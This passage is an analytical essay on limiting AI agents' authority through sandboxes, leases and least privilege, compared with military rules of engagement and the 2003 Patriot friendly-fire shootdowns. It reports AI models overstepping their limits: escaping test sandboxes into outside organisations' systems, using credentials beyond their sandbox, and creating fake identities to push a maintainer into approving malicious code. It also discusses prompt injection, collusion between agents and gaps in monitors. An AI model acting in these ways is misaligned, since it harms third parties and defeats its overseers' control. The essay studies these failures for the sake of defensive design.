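The check on an agent belongs in an ordinary program that the model cannot change. Military bounds on people have mostly worked without one. A weapons control status is an order, and a crew that ignores it can still fire. Training and the threat of punishment make that unlikely, but they are bounds on behaviour, and Miller and Shapiro would advise against relying on such bounds to constrain an adversary.

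Nuclear weapons are an exception. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of them with permissive action links, locks that keep the weapon from working until somebody enters a code from higher command, which the crew holding the weapon does not have. These locks pass this test better than any other example in this section. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, has studied them for lessons in designing computer systems.

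Limits on weapons with software fall somewhere between orders that people must follow and technical controls that prevent violations. The directive calls for cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms, which should make it harder for an enemy to change a weapon's limits. The experts' draft says the system itself must not be able to significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep assurances that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission.

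Some bounds exist only as rules. According to Tan, some weapons are technically capable of full autonomy, and only doctrine and policy limit them to semi-autonomous use. An operator, or anyone else who gains access to the settings, could turn on full autonomy. Similarly, the agent in OpenCode's planning mode was not supposed to edit files but still had a command line it could use to edit them.

A checker that cannot be corrupted can still approve the wrong action if its inputs are false. On a warship, the software that applies the doctrine statements can correctly compare a track's speed with a limit and still approve a shot at the wrong aircraft. Unlike a repository's server, which can identify its repository directly, a weapon's checker has to infer almost everything from sensors that an enemy may be trying to fool. CaMeL has a similar problem, because its interpreter correctly enforces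 the plan even when a value in it is false.

### Withdrawing permission to fire

As long as communications work, a commander can cancel a kill box or move a battery from weapons free to weapons hold by radio. On a ship, the crew can turn the key. The experts' draft calls for states to ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in time or can destroy, disarm or neutralise themselves.

Military units can lose contact with their commanders when enemies jam radios or commanders order radio silence. The US military's dictionary has long defined "autonomous operation" in air defence as what a unit does after losing all communications with higher levels. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for controlling its weapons. Losing contact therefore gives the unit more discretion, whereas an AI agent whose program loses contact with the authorization server should have less discretion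 as its leases expire.

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that had lost communications from selecting targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 text has no such sentence. Its general rule might have the same result, because a weapon that has left its limits and cannot reach the operator can only stop. But that rule applies when a weapon can't stay within the operator's intentions, and a munition that has lost its link may still be well within its time and area limits.

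A time limit partly replaces revocation. The munition that disarms at 15:00 has a kind of lease, which expires without anyone having to contact the munition. Until then, however, the commander may be unable to stop it even after learning that a hospital has moved into the square, and after impact it is too late to revoke anything. States also disagree about how much control they need in the meantime. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye says that the experts' text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase.

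Parties can also disagree about who may withdraw permission. The June memorandum also called for contracts that bar AI suppliers from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval. Such contracts would keep the decision within the chain of command, but a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault could not turn the system off without that approval.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

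In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles from the ground, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The crews worked under rules of engagement, software classified each track, and people supervised, so the weapons were bounded in principle.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed the missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

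The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended. The aircraft's IFF had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so it was operating on its own, without the wider picture its headquarters could have supplied. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

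Denial by default did not help, because every weapons control status permits firing in self-defence, and a mistaken classification was enough to trigger that exception. An order to switch to weapons hold would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, since the missile crew would still have believed they were under attack.

Narrower criteria might have prevented the Tornado's misclassification. The inquiry thought that the criteria should have matched the specific threat from Iraq, which is least privilege applied to a target list. Working communications would have given the crew a second source of information, and with a few more seconds, the classification might have changed as the Tornado's path did.

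On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. By then, commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby. According to Scharre, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the crew received an order to bring the launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired when the launchers became ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

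The standby rule was a reasonable bound, but it covered only one of two settings that together allowed a launch. The order to ready the launchers in effect gave the system the last permission it needed, though the person who issued it seems to have thought of it as preparation. A reviewer who looked at the launcher rule alone would have missed the combined effect, just as a reviewer who checks an agent's tools one at a time can miss that the agent can read private data with one and publish it with another.

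The number of opportunities for error also matters. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A process that failed once in every 500,000 observations would fail twice in a million. The board wanted better identification and communications, and more operator involvement in a system it considered largely automatic.

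A supporter of the comparison can argue that the Patriot failure resulted from violating least privilege. The target criteria were too broad, the battery kept its authority after losing contact, and one setting completed a set of permissions that nobody had meant to grant. These facts are true, but they don't explain what the crew should have done with less authority. If the battery had held fire when it lost contact, it could not have defended itself or the troops behind it from a real missile. A security engineer can usually accept a few wrongful refusals, but the Patriot crew had to choose with poor information when either mistake could cause deaths.

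### Arkin's governor and Scharre's limits on damage

Two writers on autonomous weapons come close to the computer-security view from other directions. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed an "ethical governor" in 2007. It is a separate component between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon, and it works roughly as follows:

```
permission to fire = no, unless
    a person has authorised lethal force and taken responsibility
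    the robot has identified the target well enough
    no rule forbids the attack
    at least one order requires it
```

Arkin named the ethical governor after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines from running too fast, but its design is close to complete mediation with fail-safe defaults. A related component, the "ethical adaptor", can take weapons away from the robot during a mission if they do more damage than expected, but it can't give them back. Progent's automatic updates likewise can only narrow an agent's policy.

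In one simulation, based on an incident in Afghanistan, the governor blocked fire on fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. That rule is easy to apply because a cemetery's boundaries are on a map. Deciding whether a man in a field is a fighter or a farmer is much harder, and the governor depends on other parts of the robot for that. In the Tornado case, it would have applied the law to whatever the aircraft had been classified as, even if the classification was wrong.

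Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) starts from research on industrial accidents. Complex systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody predicted, so Scharre asks how much damage a weapon could do before people regained control. If a semi-autonomous weapon makes a mistake, a person has a chance to notice before choosing the next target. A fully autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until somebody intervened or it ran out of ammunition. Scharre's question is about the weapon's authority and, like a permission check, has the advantage that its answer does not depend on why the weapon failed.

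The directive similarly applies the same limits on time and area to every failure its definition covers, including those caused by human error, software faults, cyberattacks, jamming and decoys. I think this is the best argument that engagement bounds belong with least privilege. Both are based on the assumption that something will go wrong inside the bounded system, and both are meant to limit in advance how far the consequences can reach.

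The best argument against the comparison is that computer security can check authority at the resource. A token works because the site holding the repository checks it and can refuse access. In war, the target does not check anybody's authority, so the side that fires has to do all the checking, often with sensors that the other side is trying to deceive. Capability-based security therefore has no close counterpart among weapons that search for their own targets, since these weapons are given a target description and can attack anything that fits it.

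Least authority applies better to military engagement, at least to weapons hold, weapons tight and the limits on time, area and number of attacks. These restrict what a crew or weapon can cause, and commanders can fit them to the mission. Weapons free fits the principle only as a deliberate exception inside a small area.

Some of these limits are also much firmer than others. A munition with fuel for 40 minutes cannot attack anything two hours later, and one with a single warhead cannot attack twice, even if an enemy has taken over its software. A limit on area is weaker if it depends on satellite signals, though the munition's range still limits how far it can go. A limit on target type is weaker still, because it depends on the munition's ability to tell one radar from another.

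## What limits on authority can and cannot guarantee

The general case for limiting an AI agent's authority rests on three premises:

1. An agent can do harm only by acting.
2. Every action passes a check that the agent cannot alter.
3. The check allows only what the owner has granted, and the grant excludes the harmful actions.

If all three premises are true, the agent cannot do harm, and its owner does not need to know whether it is careless, hijacked or hostile. The argument is valid, but each premise is only partly true of the agents that people use.

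### Harm through people

A program that can only print the total of a column of figures can still cost a company money if the total is wrong and an accountant relies on it. The accountant makes the payment, so a check on the program's own actions would not catch the error. One could defend the first premise by counting the printed total as an action, but the check would then have to let correct totals through and stop wrong ones, which moves the difficulty to the third premise.

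Agents make this worse because people ask them what to do. Suppose a company lets an agent only read its server logs. The agent reports a failing disk and recommends a command, and an engineer with administrator access runs it. The agent has permission only to read, but its authority includes whatever the engineer will do on its advice. Parisel describes a similar gap, which he calls gatekeeping. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access, and a conventional review of permissions can miss this. Christodorescu and colleagues count a person as a weak link in two of the 11 attacks they examined.

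Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to use a stranger's authority during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), it created fake online identities to press the maintainer of a real GitHub project to approve malicious code. The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so ordinary users should see such actions much less often.

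One refusal does not show how often people would agree. Francesco Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few facts about each opponent in online debates. They reported in 2025 that it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may be more persuasive, but changing somebody's opinion is probably easier than getting an engineer to run a dangerous command.

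An owner can narrow this channel, for instance by having the agent pick from a fixed list of diagnoses instead of writing free text. The owner can also limit what the people who take the advice are able to do. If the engineer's everyday account can restart a server but not erase its data, an engineer using that account cannot erase the data by following bad advice. Even with both measures, people still have to judge the advice. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* argues that securing the agents is not enough if someone can exploit the people around them, and that much depends on whether those people have the time and the mandate to review what agents write.

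### Flaws in the checks

The second premise depends on the trusted computing base, which here includes the operating system, the sandbox, the services that verify credentials, and all their settings. An error in any of these may let an action through unchecked.

A limit on authority is least reliable when the check that enforces it is a language model. Processors can mark an area of memory as data, so that nothing stored there can run as a program. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine building a defence on a mark that works only some of the time. Training a model never to do something is similarly unreliable, because how often the training holds depends on what the model reads.

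Even an ordinary program can only check what it can recognise. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot easily distinguish opening a project from deleting it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website. Each message has a definite meaning regardless of how the agent moved the pointer, but the website's developers have to help specify it.

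AI models have also become very good at finding flaws in software. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in a test by Anthropic. Known flaws may be easier for a model to find than new ones, since descriptions of them are public. But Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results in scans of Firefox, even though earlier Claude models had already left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

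The same scans help defenders, who can run them first and repair what they find. A small, well-maintained sandbox may become safer as a result. But a company that installs updates six months late will probably be worse off, because the agents it runs may be able to find flaws it has not yet repaired.

### Agents that left their test environments

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the access.

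Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a fourth incident, from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity.

OpenAI's models got past their containment, while Anthropic's had none, because a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet when everyone involved believed they were not. The second premise requires that a check both exist and work. Proving the sandbox's code correct would not have prevented the Anthropic failure, where the check was missing.

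In November, Anthropic reported tests of how models behave when containment is weak. It put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec covers the results:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 39% |
| **Opus 5.5** | 3.3% |
| **Mythos 5.2** | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement in the model's behaviour. The newer model was less inclined to use what it could reach, even though it is better at finding flaws. But an owner who relies on the 3.1% is relying on the model, and limits on authority are supposed to make that unnecessary. The rate is also high for an agent that works all day, if real work presents such openings as often as the tests did.

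The figure may also not carry over to real use. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. In a separate set of audits, Anthropic analysed the model's internal workings and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The awareness could make the model more careful in tests than elsewhere, or it could make the model less careful, as with the models that mistook real systems for part of an exercise.

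### Harmful uses of a useful grant

Suppose the coding assistant has permission to write to repository A until 15:00 and nothing else, and the check has no flaws. The owner asks it to fix an error in the login page. The assistant fixes it, but the new code also accepts passwords that should have expired. The site allows the write because the repository, the operation and the time are all within the permission.

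A narrower grant would not help much. The owner could limit the assistant to one file, but the login code is in that file. The owner wants to allow only correct code, and no access check can enforce this in general. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. As with the safety question for protection systems, it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is correct.

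In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that does harm using only the authority it was validly granted. It adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program, and it copies this behavior into any new version of itself that it compiles. A programmer who reads the source code of either program finds nothing wrong. The compiler writes only to the output file it is supposed to write to, so it would pass every check Hardy's capability system could make.

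An agent can cause harm without anyone intending it. In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, complete 89 programming tasks chosen for their security risks. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced contained a vulnerability. The model it used is many generations out of date, so the percentage is weak evidence about current agents, but writing a vulnerable program still requires the same permission as writing a safe one.

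Other useful permissions also allow harmful actions. An agent that may answer customers can promise them refunds the company does not owe. One that schedules hospital appointments can put an urgent patient at the end of the list. Several agents can also cause harm together even if each one's permissions are harmless on their own.

Owners can respond by splitting the permission so that the assistant may propose code but not merge it, and a person approves the code only after the project's tests pass. This is separation of privilege, and it works as long as the reviewer reads the code and could recognise the fault. The assistant also writes the explanation that comes with the code, so it could still cause harm through people by misleading the reviewer.

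A weaker conclusion still holds. If the checks work, the harm an agent does cannot exceed what its grant allows, including what other programs and people do with its output. This is useful because, although an owner cannot be sure that the assistant's code is good, they can be sure that the assistant did not read the payroll if neither it nor anything it can influence can reach the payroll.

### Smaller trusted bases, proofs and layers

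Reducing the amount of code that has to work correctly makes the second premise more credible. Verified kernels such as seL4 take this furthest, but seL4's developers reported in 2009 that the work had taken about 20 person-years for a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines of C.

AI may reduce the work needed to formally verify a sandbox. In a pre-release test, Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Formalising a proof means writing it so that a computer can check every step. The checker is a fairly small ordinary program, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. An untrusted agent could therefore help verify its own sandbox, provided that people write or carefully review the statement it has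 to prove.

Proofs can also help with the third premise. In the 1990s, George Necula proposed "proof-carrying code", in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys the host computer's safety rules, and the host checks the proof before running the program. A coding agent could be required to supply such a proof with each change. This would suit rules such as "never read outside this block of memory", but nobody knows how to write the rule "do what the customer would have wanted" in a form a checker can use.

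Owners can also put several checks in a row. If a check misses 1% of harmful attempts, and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

```
one check:                       1 − 0.99^n      (63% for n = 100)
two checks with unrelated gaps:  1 − 0.9999^n    (1% for n = 100)
```

The second line depends on the gaps being unrelated, and often they are not. In Anthropic's tests, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its released models, because the aim was to measure their full ability. Anthropic says these safeguards would have blocked what happened, but it had left them out on the understanding that the environment was sealed, so one wrong belief removed two layers of protection. Anthropic also says that it and its testing partner could have added checks, such as validating every route to the internet beforehand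 and watching the logs during the tests.

When prevention fails, narrow authority should at least reduce the damage. Anthropic ran the tests on separate machines that could not reach its sensitive systems or customer data, and it reports no harm to either. The outside organisations had no such protection. A company that restricts an agent's access to its own resources limits only its own losses. Protecting everyone else requires limits on what the agent can send out, and companies have less reason to pay for those.

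### Mistakes, injections and an agent's own aims

A check ignores the reason for a request, but the chance of getting around it depends heavily on that reason. The table shows how each cause would exploit the gaps in the three premises:

| | Mistake | Prompt injection | Agent's own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misleading people** | wrong advice, honestly explained | mostly text that an outsider prepared | arguments fitted to each reader |
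| **Getting past checks** | by accident | a known flaw, or a search on the outsider's orders | a search whenever an opportunity arises |
| **Misusing a valid grant** | ordinary errors | one harm that the outsider chose | harm chosen because reviewers will miss it |

Limits on authority work best against mistakes. An agent that tries to delete the wrong file by mistake is not looking for a gap in the sandbox, so even a flawed check will usually stop it. Mistakes also tend to be visible afterwards because nobody tries to hide them, so a test or a reviewer can catch many of them.

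Limiting an agent's authority still works fairly well against prompt injection. An outside attacker usually cannot see the agent's tools or how its owner reviews its actions, and often has to write the whole attack in advance. If the agent's permissions exclude what the attacker wants, the attack fails unless it also defeats a check. But the attacker can try again on thousands of other agents, and needs only one whose permissions were granted carelessly.

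An agent with its own aims would be the hardest case. It would know its tools, read the reviewers' comments and have many chances to act. It could do its job properly for months while waiting for a grant that suited it. The 1% in the formula above would be misleading, because the agent could choose its attempts instead of making them at random. Limits that depend on a person's attention would fail first. A firm limit would still hold, because a model without any route to the payroll cannot read it, no matter how long it waits.

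There is little evidence that agents pursue aims of their own. Anthropic saw no sign of it in the three incidents it disclosed in July. In September, it reported that models had exceeded their permissions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and had done so to finish the user's task. That rate could still mean almost 100 cases per million completions, and it includes only the cases that monitoring detected.

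These cases do not fit neatly into any column of the table. An agent determined to finish its task may search for a way past an obstacle as hard as a hostile agent would, even if its only goal is the one its owner set. The three models in the July disclosure reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself that they were not. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing much from three incidents, but they show why an owner should not set weaker limits merely because an agent seems to mean well.

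### Bounded systems as a general design

Some writers want to build whole AI systems, or whole economies of them, out of parts with narrow authority.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that very capable AI does not have to be a single agent with long-term goals. It could consist of many services that each do a bounded task with bounded resources and then deliver a result. Developing new services would also be a service. In Drexler's view, wide knowledge need not bring wide-ranging goals, though people often assume it does. A translation system, for example, needs to know a great deal about the world, but its task ends when it delivers the text.

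Drexler later applied this to large undertakings, under the name "open agency". Some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose among them, and further systems carry out the separate steps. This is separation of privilege, since no single model both decides what to do and has the authority to do it. It fails if the systems collude against their owners. Drexler thinks designers can make this difficult by using models with different training and competing roles. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* is less optimistic, because coordination between agents may look the same as harmless conversation even to someone who can read all of it.

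Mark Miller reached a similar position through his work on capabilities. In a 1988 paper, Miller and Drexler proposed building software as a market, in which objects own resources and trade with each other. *The Structure of Authority*, which Miller wrote with Bill Tulloh and Jonathan Shapiro in 2004, applies least authority at four levels: the people in an organisation, the applications each person runs, the modules in each application, and the objects in each module. The limits compound. If each person held a tenth of the organisation's authority, each application a tenth of that person's and each module a tenth of the application's, a hijacked module would have a thousandth of the total. Real authority does not divide so evenly, but loose limits at every level can still restrict a module more than a strict limit at only one.

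Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann extended the idea to society in *Gaming the Future* (2022). They compare the problem of powerful AI to the older problem of powerful institutions, which people have managed partly by dividing power among them. The comparison supports having many bounded systems rather than one unbounded one. It is less reassuring about persuasion, because institutions with limited formal powers have often gained influence by convincing the people who held the powers they lacked.

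Companies already sell some bounded services built on very capable models. Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos 5.2, but business customers without that access can use it through Claude Security, a service that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they get fixed. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs, such as a patch. The model is equally capable either way, but the service gives users less authority. A patch can still contain an error, so the customer has to test it.

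### The value of broad authority

The main objection to limiting agents' authority is that agents are worth having because their authority is broad. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which only advise will lose to systems which act. An adviser has to wait for a person to carry out each step, which is slow and expensive. Systems that choose their own actions can also become more intelligent, because they can decide which data to collect and which calculations are worth doing. Companies would therefore keep turning tools into agents, even if everyone agreed that tools were safer.

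Events since then have mostly supported Branwen's prediction. People could have kept language models as advisers, but they gave them email accounts, command lines and company credit cards. Many users of Claude Code gave it broader permissions or turned off its approval prompts.

However, the objection conflates two things an owner may value. One is range, the ability of the same assistant to fix a build in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon. The assistant does not need to hold all its authority at once to do both, so leases and task-specific tokens can preserve most of its range. Similarly, an accountant with fifty clients does not need all fifty sets of books open at the same time.

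The other is discretion, meaning that the agent decides what to do next from what it finds. Here narrow limits do prevent agents from completing some tasks. CaMeL completed far fewer banking tasks with its policies on, though Randori's better results suggest that part of this loss came from CaMeL's design rather than from narrow limits themselves. The rest of the loss is mainly in open-ended jobs such as "find out why sales are down and do something about it". Nobody can list in advance the actions that such a job needs, so nobody can write a grant that excludes the harmful ones.

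An owner can still divide such a job by giving the agent wide access to read the sales data and asking it to propose a change before it acts. The owner then has to wait for the proposal and judge it. That is worthwhile for a price change that affects every customer, but not for the hundreds of small decisions in an ordinary week. Owners who want those decisions made quickly will have to accept some harm within the grant, and choose the grant so that they can tolerate that harm.
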